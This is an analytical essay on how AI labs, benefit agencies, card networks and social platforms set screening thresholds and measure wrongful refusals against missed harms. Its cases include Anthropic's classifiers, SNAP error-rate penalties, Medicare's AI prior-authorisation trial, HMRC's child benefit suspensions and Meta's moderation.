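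Anthropic changed the silent safeguard in two days and answered the bypass in under three weeks, but its first large cut in biology blocks came 59 days after launch, and the cut in cybersecurity blocks came after 84. Loosening a classifier safely is harder than adding one more thing to block, which probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic had also told users in advance to expect a wait.

Anthropic's records may become less useful for finding mistakes. When it launched Fable 5, it required all business traffic on the model to be retained for 30 days, partly to help it identify false positives. Customers disliked this, and since September eligible customers have been able to use Fable 5.1 with no retention. Under a planned replacement, customers will keep the data on their own systems and by default do any human review themselves. This is good for privacy, but customers will then be better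 placed than Anthropic to discover wrongful blocks, and will have to decide whether to report them.

### Verified access

Labs can also adjust safeguards according to who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program offer looser safeguards to vetted people and organisations. OpenAI introduced a similar process for Codex so that developers doing security work could verify themselves and keep using the stronger model.

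Verifying users can reduce both wrongful denials and wrongful approvals, because it gives the system more information. Suppose a question about growing a virus comes from somebody dangerous 10% of the time, which is odds of one to nine. If the odds are 100 times lower for vetted laboratory scientists, they are one to 900, or a probability of about 0.1%. A system that blocks requests above a 4.8% probability of danger would block the public and let the scientists through.

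Vetting may not be enough for the worst risks. The previous section's rough threshold for biological attacks was one in 100,000, and 0.1% is a hundred times higher. A lab that believes these numbers would still have to block verified scientists, or watch them closely and limit what they can do. Vetting is also weakest against the people Anthropic says it fears most, well-resourced groups that know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. For example, a state weapons programme can supply a real laboratory and staff.

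The programmes also leave out many legitimate users. In September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access. An epidemiologist in Nairobi had to use an Opus model for virology, whatever her qualifications. Students, amateurs and patients reading about their own rare infections can't easily show a professional need. People who build AI models have no such programme, although theirs was the field with the silent safeguard. Someone who doesn't realise that a classifier is degrading her results has no reason to apply.

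Even the intended users had to wait. At launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join within weeks. It had enrolled its first participants in the life sciences programme by 1 September, 12 weeks after launch.

A verification programme can also make a lab's figures look better without improving the classifier. When verified professionals leave the general system, its figures no longer include the wrongful blocks they would have faced. Applicants who are turned down remain blocked, and the lab can now say that they failed verification.

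### When a flag leads to the police

Labs also have to decide when a flagged conversation is serious enough to report to the police. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. Its staff had considered telling the Canadian police but decided the case did not meet the company's rule, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

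Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for reporting accounts more flexible, because a person planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time in a chat. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

OpenAI had said its old rule was strict because an unnecessary police visit can distress a family and intrude on people's privacy. Such visits are likely because so few users plan attacks. If one user in a million is planning an attack and the company wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the others, then even if it catches every planner, it will send the police to about 100 harmless people, including novelists and teenagers who are venting, for each dangerous one.

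The new rule could still be right, since eight deaths matter far more than 100 unpleasant visits, and OpenAI might be much more accurate than this. To find out, it would need to learn how the visits turned out, and only the police and the families will know that unless somebody tells the company.

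## How benefit agencies and health insurers set their checks

Benefit agencies have less freedom than AI labs to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is, because laws, budgets and contracts determine which errors cost them money and which ones their auditors must look for. In several large American and British programmes, overpayments cost an agency a lot of money, but turning eligible people away costs it almost nothing.

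### Food assistance and the 6% line

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, helps roughly 36 million Americans buy groceries. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits, while the states decide who gets them. Each year the states together review about 50,000 household files, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks about half of them, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*.

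The department uses these reviews to calculate each state's payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments, divided by the total paid. USDA (2025) put the national rate for the 2024 fiscal year at 10.93%, of which 9.26 points were overpayments and 1.67 were underpayments. These figures exclude errors below about $56. USDA (2026) put the 2025 rate at 10.62%. The rate does not measure fraud, and most of the errors are honest mistakes by households or caseworkers.

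Under the older rules, a state with a higher error rate than the national average could owe a penalty, but it could settle by investing half the money in fixing its errors (Fox 5 New York's *USDA*). The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, is much harsher. From the 2028 fiscal year, a state will pay 5% of its benefit costs if its rate is at least 6%, 10% if it is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%.

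Based on 2025 error rates, 35 states could have to pay a share of their benefit costs, 13 of them at the top level, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Only nine states had rates under 6%. Another six and the District of Columbia had rates above 13.32%, and the law exempts them at first. So a state with a 12% error rate may owe 15% of its benefit costs in 2028, while a state with a 14% rate owes nothing that year.

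A wrongful refusal does not raise the payment error rate, because reviewers calculate it from households that are receiving benefits. If a caseworker mistakenly awards a family $300 a month instead of the $400 it is due, the missing $100 counts as an error, but if the caseworker mistakenly refuses the family altogether, there is no payment to check. The USDA publishes a separate error rate for refused and closed cases, but the new charges don't depend on it. Iowa's was 45.70% in 2024, including procedural faults as well as wrong decisions, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. Iowa HHS (2026), the state's health department, has since announced that its 2025 payment error rate was below 6%, so Iowa will owe nothing in 2028.

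A made-up example shows how strong the incentive is near the 6% threshold. A state pays out $1 billion a year with an error rate of 6.2%, so it will owe about $50 million. Some of its households have irregular earnings, and 30% of what the state pays them is overpayment. If it turned away enough of these households to cut spending by $8.4 million, its error rate would fall just below 6% and the $50 million bill would disappear. The families would lose about $5.9 million they were due, but that money would have come from the federal government.

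A state can do this unintentionally. If it asks people with irregular earnings for more documents, some of them will miss the deadline. SNAP enrolment has fallen since the law passed, although the law also extended work requirements, which would lower enrolment anyway. States can also cut errors without refusing anyone. Iowa credits clearer policies, staff training and better case reviews.

### The tools states are buying

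Software companies have noticed the new charges. SAS, which sells a tool for finding SNAP errors, quotes one of its own staff saying such software has gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have". Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes the software several states have bought and what those states report about it.

| State | Tool | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules to check cases before approval | 17,500 reviews in three months, $150,000 in potential payment errors |
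| Nevada | SAS software that gives each case a risk score, about $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments found during the first two months |
| West Virginia | The same SAS software, nearly $900,000 | Due to be fully running by early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine-learning software, $4 million approved | Seven members of Congress have questioned the plan |

Michigan's tool found less than $9 of possible error per review. That amount alone would hardly justify the work, but the new law makes each dollar of error matter much more to a state near one of its thresholds.

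Michigan, which relied on MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud, has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that was correct. Nevada says its tool has led to no wrongful denials or delays, but to know that, it would have to recheck the cases that were refused after a flag. Nevada also had little to fix, since its error rate was already well below the national average before it bought the software, as SAS acknowledges.

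Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all stress that a caseworker makes the final decision. MiDAS, by contrast, decided many cases alone. But wrongly overruling a flag adds to the state's error rate, while following a flag and wrongly refusing a family does not. Staff who hear only about the first kind of mistake will probably come to trust the flags too much.

The same software could help claimants, because underpayments count toward the error rate too, and a state therefore has reason to look for families who get less than they should. The results Michigan and Nevada have announced don't report underpaid families separately. Advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) see little evidence of safeguards around these systems.

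### Why Social Security rechecks its approvals

As with SNAP, the law on federal disability benefits in the United States requires more checking for wrongful approvals than for wrongful denials. State agencies decide most claims for the Social Security Administration. The Administration must review at least half of the approved adult claims before payment begins. No law requires it to review a set share of the denials.

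In fiscal year 2024, the Social Security Administration reviewed 354,496 of 691,173 state disability approvals, according to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. It sent 14,616 back to the states and expected 5,707 of those to become denials. The reviews cost $74 million, including appeals, and the agency estimates that they will save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for each dollar spent.

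In the same estimates, the Administration expects only about 3,100 of the 5,707 new denials to remain after all appeals. The other 2,600 or so people, 45% of the total, will have an approval taken away and then win it back. The $74 million includes the government's cost of handling their appeals but not the months they spend without an income.

Denials get a lighter check. The Social Security Administration's manual *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) describes "targeted denial reviews", in which a predictive model picks out the denials most likely to be wrong. These reviews are discretionary. The state has to correct any errors they find, but the errors don't count against its accuracy score. Denials can still affect that score, because the ordinary quality reviews that determine it cover the states' decisions in general.

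Treating the two errors differently is partly justified. As in Prendergast's model, people appeal against wrongful refusals but not against wrongful approvals, so a wrong approval may continue for decades unless the agency looks for it. A compulsory review of approvals makes up for that. But not everyone who is wrongly refused appeals, because disability claimants are often ill and short of money, and some give up.

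The accounting also discourages checks on denials. Suppose reviewers of denials found 3,100 people who should have been approved, with claims worth as much as the ones above. By the same formula, the reviews would appear to have lost the government more than $900 million, although they would have corrected just as many mistakes. Officials who have to justify their budgets by savings can't easily defend a programme like that.

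Wrongful denials also occur in retirement benefits, where eligibility depends mainly on a worker's earnings record. Social Security News (2026), a blog, quotes a January audit by the Social Security Administration's inspector general, which found that staff had denied claims without properly checking for "lag earnings", recent pay not yet on the worker's record. The auditors warned that without better controls the agency would keep denying people millions of dollars they were entitled to. Social Security News suggests the problem is more common in disability claims.

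### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65 or with disabilities, began a trial requiring approval before treatment (prior authorisation) for 13 kinds of service. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

Before the WISeR trial, traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, virtually every patient in Medicare Advantage, the version run by private insurers, needs prior authorisation for something, and Congress has investigated several large insurers over wrongful denials. The government launched the trial while pressing private insurers to use prior authorisation less.

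Doctors submit a patient's records through a website run by a private contractor. AI software approves requests that clearly meet Medicare's criteria, and a human clinician must review every denial. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, KFF Health News reports a claim by Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, that 88% of requests whose records support approval get an immediate yes. If he is right, about 12% of the requests that deserve approval wait for a person to review them. That 12% serves as a false positive rate for the automated step, although it depends on the company's own judgement of which requests deserved approval.

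The contractors' pay is the most disputed part of the design. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, they earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, and lose the payment for that case if the patient wins on appeal. Suppose the share is 10%, so that refusing a $1,000 procedure earns a contractor $100, and one wrongful refusal in ten is overturned on appeal. The contractor then earns an average of $90 from each wrongful refusal and nothing from an approval. To remove the profit, each lost appeal would have to cost the contractor a $900 penalty on top of the lost $100.

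Other incentives push the contractor toward approval. An automatic approval costs the contractor little, while a denial takes up a clinician's time. Medicare can also discipline a contractor that refuses too much, and it intervened early. Between January and March, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials it questioned. The public learned of these letters only in October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had sued for the records.

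Most of the published figures on harm are about delay:

- CMS promised decisions within 72 hours. At the University of Washington's hospitals they were taking 15 to 20 days in April, against one to three days before the trial, according to a report from Sen. Cantwell's office. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for spinal injections to relieve pain.
- Payment can be late even after approval. A radiologist in Tulsa told KFF Health News that claims due for payment within 15 days were taking six to eight weeks.
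- Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma, made two trips to Oklahoma City for one injection, ten hours on the road in all, because nobody had told him beforehand that he needed approval.

Doctors also described denials that looked like plain mistakes. The Tulsa radiologist had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer denied the operation because of numbness. Doctors suspect that the AI garbled the records. Friese said he had not heard of the software making such errors, and a hurried human reviewer could have made the same mistake.

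Doctors' anecdotes can't give a rate, and KFF Health News mostly heard from people with a grievance. But Undark (2026), a science magazine, cites investigations that found delays and denials in each of the six states in the trial. Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS in June asking for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The first batch of about 1,000 pages that EFF obtained included reports of harm to patients (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*).

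Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS office in charge of the trial, answered that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". He said a payment backlog in Arizona was being cleared and the agency valued doctors' feedback. CMS had reason to pick these services. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which cover wounds, had risen nearly 700% in two years, which worried the health department's inspector general. Medicare's payment advisers had reported overuse of kyphoplasty, an operation on spinal fractures. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards ordering too much. Sutton also acknowledged that only a small percentage of doctors commit waste, fraud or abuse, so most of those who now have to send in paperwork have done nothing wrong.

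The first study of the trial's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the first six months, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the trial didn't change significantly.

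Levin-Scherz, a doctor, describes the targeted services as low-value care that might still benefit some patients. If he is right, most of the drop in their use was probably an improvement. But the researchers could not tell whether the missing care was needed, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*. Some of the drop came from patients whose doctors never requested authorization, and those patients won't appear in any count of denials or appeals.

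More than 18,600 people in Washington state used the affected services through traditional Medicare in 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. A fall of 15% to 20% would mean roughly 2,800 to 3,700 fewer patients a year. The government would save the same amount whether those patients were better off without the treatment or in pain at home. Researchers would need to follow the patients to find out which.

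### Child benefit in Britain

HMRC had a business case for its check on parents who seemed to have left the country, although no private contractor or error-rate penalty was involved. From the pilot, it projected savings of £366 million over five years, or about £14 for each pound spent, when the government usually expects £3. HMRC's assessment described the harm to eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden". HMRC tracked the losses it prevented but had no direct measure of how claimants fared.

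The roughly 14,000 eligible families among the 23,794 whose payments stopped faced a larger burden than that. Parents who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. HMRC had not tested this form, and believes most of the families got it. The search also went back five years instead of the pilot's 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout began.

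The errors came to light through families such as Sharna Vincent's, which missed a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of a serious illness. *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that two years later Vincent got a letter based on records showing that the family had left the country. The article was published by The Detail, an investigative website in Belfast that broke the story with The Guardian. In another case, a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Most of the travel data came from what airlines submit before departure, so a family could be listed as having flown when it had not.

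The National Audit Office found that calls to HMRC from the affected families rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, faster than the number of open cases. Complaints about child benefit checks didn't rise, so managers who watched only complaints would have seen no sign of a problem.

After newspapers and MPs took up the story, HMRC stopped opening cases, apologised and brought back a simpler version of the payroll check it had dropped. By mid-November the check alone had restored 5,327 payments, so HMRC already had records good enough to reinstate more than a fifth of the suspended families. A committee of MPs called HMRC's approach "cavalier", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

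HMRC struggled to count its mistakes even under public scrutiny. In December a minister told Parliament that 14,994 of the families were eligible, about four times the earlier official figure (Laleye, *HMRC warning*, 2025). The next month HMRC reported that 17,048 had their payments back (Civil Service World, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). In March it found errors in its own records and cut the number of eligible families to about 13,700 (letter summarised in Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*, 2026). The auditors later put the total at 14,156.

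By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. That is about 23 pence for each of the families whose payments it had wrongly suspended, so the harm barely appears in the accounts. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of what HMRC had expected for the year, mainly because it had investigated fewer families.

Since March HMRC has written to families first and suspended payment only if a parent doesn't answer within a month. This protects eligible families at very little cost. At £27.05 a week for one child, a month's benefit is about £117. Paying that to the 9,010 families who proved ineligible would have cost about £1.1 million, under 2% of the savings, and HMRC could have tried to reclaim the money. Suspending everyone at once withheld about £1.7 million a month from families who were entitled to it. Both totals assume one child per family and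 would be higher if larger families were counted.

### The case for strict checks

The strongest evidence for strict checks comes from the pandemic. In 2020, Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed, and states paid the money out fast. The Labor Department later put the programme's improper payment rate at 36%. Weidinger (2026) argues that this figure understates what taxpayers lost, in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group.

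When the base rate is that high, a strict check wrongly denies few claims for each fraud it stops. If 36% of claims were bad, the classifier from the first section would have a wrong-denial share of under 2% instead of 91%. But "improper" payments can include payments to eligible people that broke some rule, so the share of truly bad claims may have been well below 36%.

Outside emergencies, the losses are smaller but still large. SNAP's improper payments, including underpayments, came to $10.1 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Terryberry (2025) argues in *Food Stamp Program Integrity Measures Will Lower Costs for States* that the official error rates are too low. Her publisher, the Foundation for Government Accountability, campaigns for tighter welfare rules. The USDA does exclude small errors from the rates, which supports her argument, but this hides small underpayments too. In Britain,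 HMRC estimates that it overpays £270 million a year in child benefit, 2% of the total, mostly because parents don't report changes in their circumstances. A parent may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so an error can go on for years.

The base rate of fraud may also rise. An official from the Social Security inspector general's office, quoted in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (Graham, 2026), warned that criminals are turning to AI as well.

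A targeted check can also be kinder than checking everyone. HMRC considered asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. Some eligible parents would surely have lost their payments by missing the deadline. In its targeted check, HMRC investigated 23,794 families, about 0.3% of the total. The auditors criticised how HMRC ran the check but told it to keep trying new methods.

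Claimants can suffer from overpayments too. American states have to recover SNAP overpayments from the household, even when the mistake was the state's. If a caseworker's error gives a family an extra $100 a month, a check in the first month would leave the family owing $100. If nobody notices for two years, the family owes $2,400, most of it already spent. This family is better off under a strict check, so agencies can honestly describe accuracy as a service to claimants.

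That argument supports checking early and correcting the amount. It does little to justify refusing the family or stopping its payments while the agency investigates, since a family that qualifies for $300 a month is much worse off with nothing than with $400 and a debt. It also applies equally to underpayments, which families can't easily detect because the benefit calculations are complicated.

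## How payment firms and online platforms set their filters

A business loses money when it turns away a good customer, while a benefit agency usually saves money when it wrongly refuses someone. Payment firms and online platforms should therefore have a reason to avoid and count wrongful denials that most agencies lack. That reason is stronger when the firm that sets the filter also bears the loss.

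### Who pays for each error in a card purchase

Two screens stand between Anna and her boots. The shop runs one, often through a processor such as Stripe, and the bank that issued her card runs the other. Either can stop the payment. For an online purchase, the costs of a mistake usually fall like this:

| | A fraud goes through | A good payment is declined |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Loses the goods, returns the money and pays a fee for the dispute | Loses the profit on the sale and perhaps the customer |
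| Issuing bank | Bears the loss if it had vouched for the buyer, for example after sending her a code | Loses its small fee on the payment |
| Cardholder | Gets the money back, but has to dispute the charge and replace the card | Loses time and sometimes the purchase |

When a filter misses fraud, the shop receives a dispute, or chargeback, with a date, an amount and a stated reason. The number of disputes is only a rough count of misses. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016), in *Chargebacks*, found that fraud accounts for about half of all disputes, and that remote payments have a much higher dispute rate than payments in person. Many of the non-fraud disputes concern problems such as goods that never arrived.

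A declined sale leaves no such bill. Suppose the bank earns $2 on a $100 payment and the shop makes a profit of $10. If the bank declines Anna's payment by mistake, which the trade calls a false decline, it bears a sixth of the two firms' combined loss, and neither firm bears the loss of her time. If she then pays with another card, the shop loses nothing. If she buys the boots elsewhere, another shop gets the sale, so a false decline can cost a particular shop much more than it costs the public.

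### What the card networks punish

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set the rules for banks and shops. Every month, Visa (2025) divides the combined number of reported frauds and disputes on a shop's remote payments by the number of payments that went through. In most regions, a shop breaks the limit if this ratio reaches 1.5%, down from 2.2% before April 2026, and it has at least 1,500 frauds and disputes in the month. The payment company Checkout.com lists a charge of $8 for every dispute or reported fraud at a shop over the limit (*What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*).

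Neither number in that ratio includes declined payments. Visa counts them in a separate measure of "enumeration", in which criminals guess card numbers by trying many payments, but it treats them there as evidence of an attack.

Visa's charge can make it profitable to refuse good customers. Imagine an American shop that takes 100,000 payments of $100 a month, of which 1,600 are frauds. It loses goods worth $90 on each fraud, makes $10 on each good sale, and owes Visa a charge of $12,800. If it refused another 2,200 payments, 110 of them frauds, it would have only 1,490 frauds and avoid the charge. It would save $9,900 in goods and the $12,800 charge but give up $20,900 of profit on 2,090 honest customers, leaving it $1,800 better off. Without the charge, refusing those payments would have cost the shop $11,000.

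Few shops get this close to the limit, since only 0.068% of remote card payments in Europe are fraudulent. But the limit on an acquirer, the company that handles card payments for many shops, is much lower. If an acquirer's overall ratio reaches 0.7%, Visa treats it as excessive and charges for every shop in the acquirer's portfolio with a ratio of 0.5% or more. An acquirer near the limit has reason to press its shops to screen more strictly.

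The networks also have some rules against excessive caution. Visa forbids banks from blocking all payments from a particular place or type of merchant, with exceptions such as a temporary block during an attack. Under Mastercard's *Revised Standards for Europe Region PSD2 RTS Compliance for Remote Electronic Transactions* (2022), banks faced a charge if they demanded extra identity checks on more than 5% of the payments that a shop's acquirer had marked as exempt. Visa also has fees connected with declined payments, described in Kalixa's *Visa System Integrity Fees*, but these concern how merchants respond to a decline. None of these rules makes a bank or a shop pay for refusing an individual good payment.

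### Estimates from people with something to sell

Most published figures on false declines come from companies that sell payment services, or research they sponsored. Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives*, which the fraud-screening company Riskified sponsored, estimated that $118 billion of good American payments were declined in a year. It also reported that 15% of cardholders had had a payment declined for suspected fraud, and that 32% of these people had stopped shopping with the merchant. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini 2018), from the same research firm, found that only 6.7% of consumers were affected in 2017. Banks may have become more accurate, or the two studies may have counted different people.

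According to PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Report False Declines Cost Them Sales*, nearly half of merchants estimate that they decline up to 5% of good orders, which PYMNTS equates with $50 billion in lost revenue. That range includes zero, and merchants can't narrow it using their own records.

A failure rate for online payments seems to have turned into a false decline rate as it spread. PYMNTS and the payment company Nuvei found that 11% of American firms' online payments fail, which can happen because a card has expired or an account is empty. *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?*, a blog post on the financial news site Finextra, repeats a claim by the payment company Worldpay that 11% of American online payments are falsely declined. If both were true, every failed payment would be a wrongful denial. Visa advertises an average approval rate of 96.3% for one of its systems,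 so at most 3.7% of the payments on that system can be false declines, and probably far fewer.

Official statistics give little information about false declines. The Kansas City Fed, part of the American central bank, tracks fraud losses in its 2026 briefing on debit cards, and the European report with the 0.068% figure also counts fraud. No central bank or university seems to have published a widely used estimate of false declines. The evidence is too weak to show how common they are, or to support the claim, popular with vendors, that false declines cost more than fraud.

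Many banks could produce a better figure for wrongful declines, because after declining a payment they text the customer to ask whether she made it. The share who answer yes would be a useful estimate, though some people never reply.

### Meta's looser thresholds

Meta has published more about its wrongful denials than the payment industry has. In January 2025 it announced that it would remove fewer posts, citing its own mistakes. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding removals made to fight large spam attacks. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

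According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. It raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report a post before it acted.

By the end of March 2025, Meta's mistakes in the United States had fallen by half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a reduction of more than 75%. But fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean more accurate removals. A platform that goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 400 removals with 38 makes about 75% fewer mistakes but still gets 9.5% of its removals wrong. Something similar may have happened at Meta, which was also removing less in many policy areas. For the third quarter of 2025,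 Meta reported that just under 10% of its denials worldwide were wrong on Facebook and just under 13% on Instagram.

Meta also counted its mistakes that quarter. There were 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative site The Post Millennial. That is more than half a million a day, though far below the upper limit Meta had published. In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A company that tracked only the harmful posts it missed could have mistaken that bug for an improvement.

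For the opposite error, Meta uses prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. It reported that prevalence barely changed for most kinds of content after January 2025. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
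| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Meta adjusted its detection tools |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta's explanations could all be right. Because the labelling changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from looser thresholds, though Meta says some of the first increase did.

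The press paid more attention to the harmful posts than to the drop in mistakes. Engadget's article on the first quarter of 2025, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, mentioned only in the body that Meta had halved its mistakes. About one more view in every 10,000 was of harassment.

### Two measures that cannot be compared

Prevalence counts views of harmful posts, while Meta's figure for wrongful removals counts posts. A harmful post seen by a million people adds a million times as much to prevalence as one seen by a single person. A wrongly removed post counts once, however many people would have seen it, because Meta can't observe views that never happened. Nobody can tell from these two figures whether a change of threshold was worthwhile without also estimating how many people would have seen the wrongly removed posts.

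Meta's headline figure for wrongful removals is also a single percentage for each platform, and spam dominates it. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter, but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement, according to Meta. Suppose 92% of 300 million spam removals are correct, but only 50% of 8 million violence removals are. The overall figure would still be 91%, so a journalist whose war report was removed would learn almost nothing from it about the filter responsible. Meta already measures precision separately for different kinds of content to add up its mistakes, so it could publish those numbers too.

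### Bans for suspected child abuse

Some of the worst wrongful denials on platforms have come from filters meant to detect child sexual exploitation. In 2022 The New York Times reported the case of a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's infection at a nurse's request before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account.

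In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users reported similar accusations. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people with suspended accounts contacted the broadcaster, many of them wrongly accused of breaking Meta's rules on child exploitation. Meta suspended the account of a 21-year-old woman in Texas for just over two weeks without telling her which post was the problem. She wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops.

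Nobody knows how many of these bans were wrong. Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem, and some people who complain will be guilty. Still, even a very accurate filter would wrongly accuse many people. Meta's platforms have more than three billion users, so wrongly accusing one in 100,000 of them in a year would affect 30,000 people.

Platforms generally keep their thresholds secret, but Meta's rules suggest that it sets a low one for child exploitation. Most violations earn a "strike", and a user has to collect several before losing the account. A single violation involving child exploitation can be enough, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions. Meta lets people appeal against removals "unless there are extreme safety concerns".

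The obvious reason is the harm to children, but platforms also face legal and political pressure. American law requires them to report apparent child abuse material when they learn of it, and Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. In July 2026 India's government ordered Instagram to disable ads that promoted such material and demanded an explanation. In its response, described in *Meta Removes Child Abuse Ads After Government Notice* (2026), Meta said it had automatically removed over 4 million suspicious accounts worldwide in the past year. Like a total of "fraud prevented", that number would be larger if Meta had removed more innocent people's accounts.

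The cost rule supports a low threshold for child exploitation bans, but perhaps not as low as it first seems. If leaving an abuser's account open is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary wrongful ban, the threshold is 0.1%. But a ban for child exploitation also accuses someone of a terrible crime. If that makes a wrongful ban ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 1%. A platform could also set a very low threshold for hiding an image until somebody has checked it and a much higher one for closing the account.

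Human review does not always correct a mistake. A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, appealed against his ban in May 2025. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the ban in June and upheld it. Instagram restored the account in late July with an apology, then banned him again a few hours after the BBC asked about his case. In other cases, the filter may have been right about the material but wrong about the person. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged exploitation material, but Constantin reports that hackers had taken over the accounts.

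### Who gets a ban reversed

Several of these bans were reversed because reporters drew attention to them. The Texan woman had already appealed when the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office, and Meta restored her account about seven hours later. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband to nearly a million followers, lost her accounts over an accusation of fraud. A week after she appealed, Meta told her its decision was final.

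Prominent customers fare better than ordinary ones. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, and Meta said its automated protections had made a mistake (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his reach. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally and set a fine of about $98,000 for each day it disobeyed. Meta denied favouring anyone and blamed technical errors. The measures it listed for the court included a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account.

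These cases are exceptions to the claim that wrongful denials go unseen. They made headlines because the people affected were famous, knew exactly when the restriction began, and were restricted during a campaign. The claim also needs a second qualification, because a platform's failure to catch harmful posts can go unseen too. In the case before the Oversight Board, a man posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta closed his account only after she had complained to people she knew at the company.

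### When keeping customers makes a firm count

Sometimes the money a firm earns from a customer does protect her from being wrongly blocked. Horwitz and Tham, citing internal documents obtained by Reuters, report that Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charges the advertiser more if the estimate is lower but still suspicious. Under the cost rule, a 95% threshold makes sense only if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue. According to the documents, Meta earns about $7 billion a year from the most suspicious ads. The company reports removing 159 million scam ads in 2025, but a firm that earns money from both legitimate and fraudulent customers has reason to avoid blocks in general. This makes it more lenient, but doesn't require it to find out which blocks were wrong.

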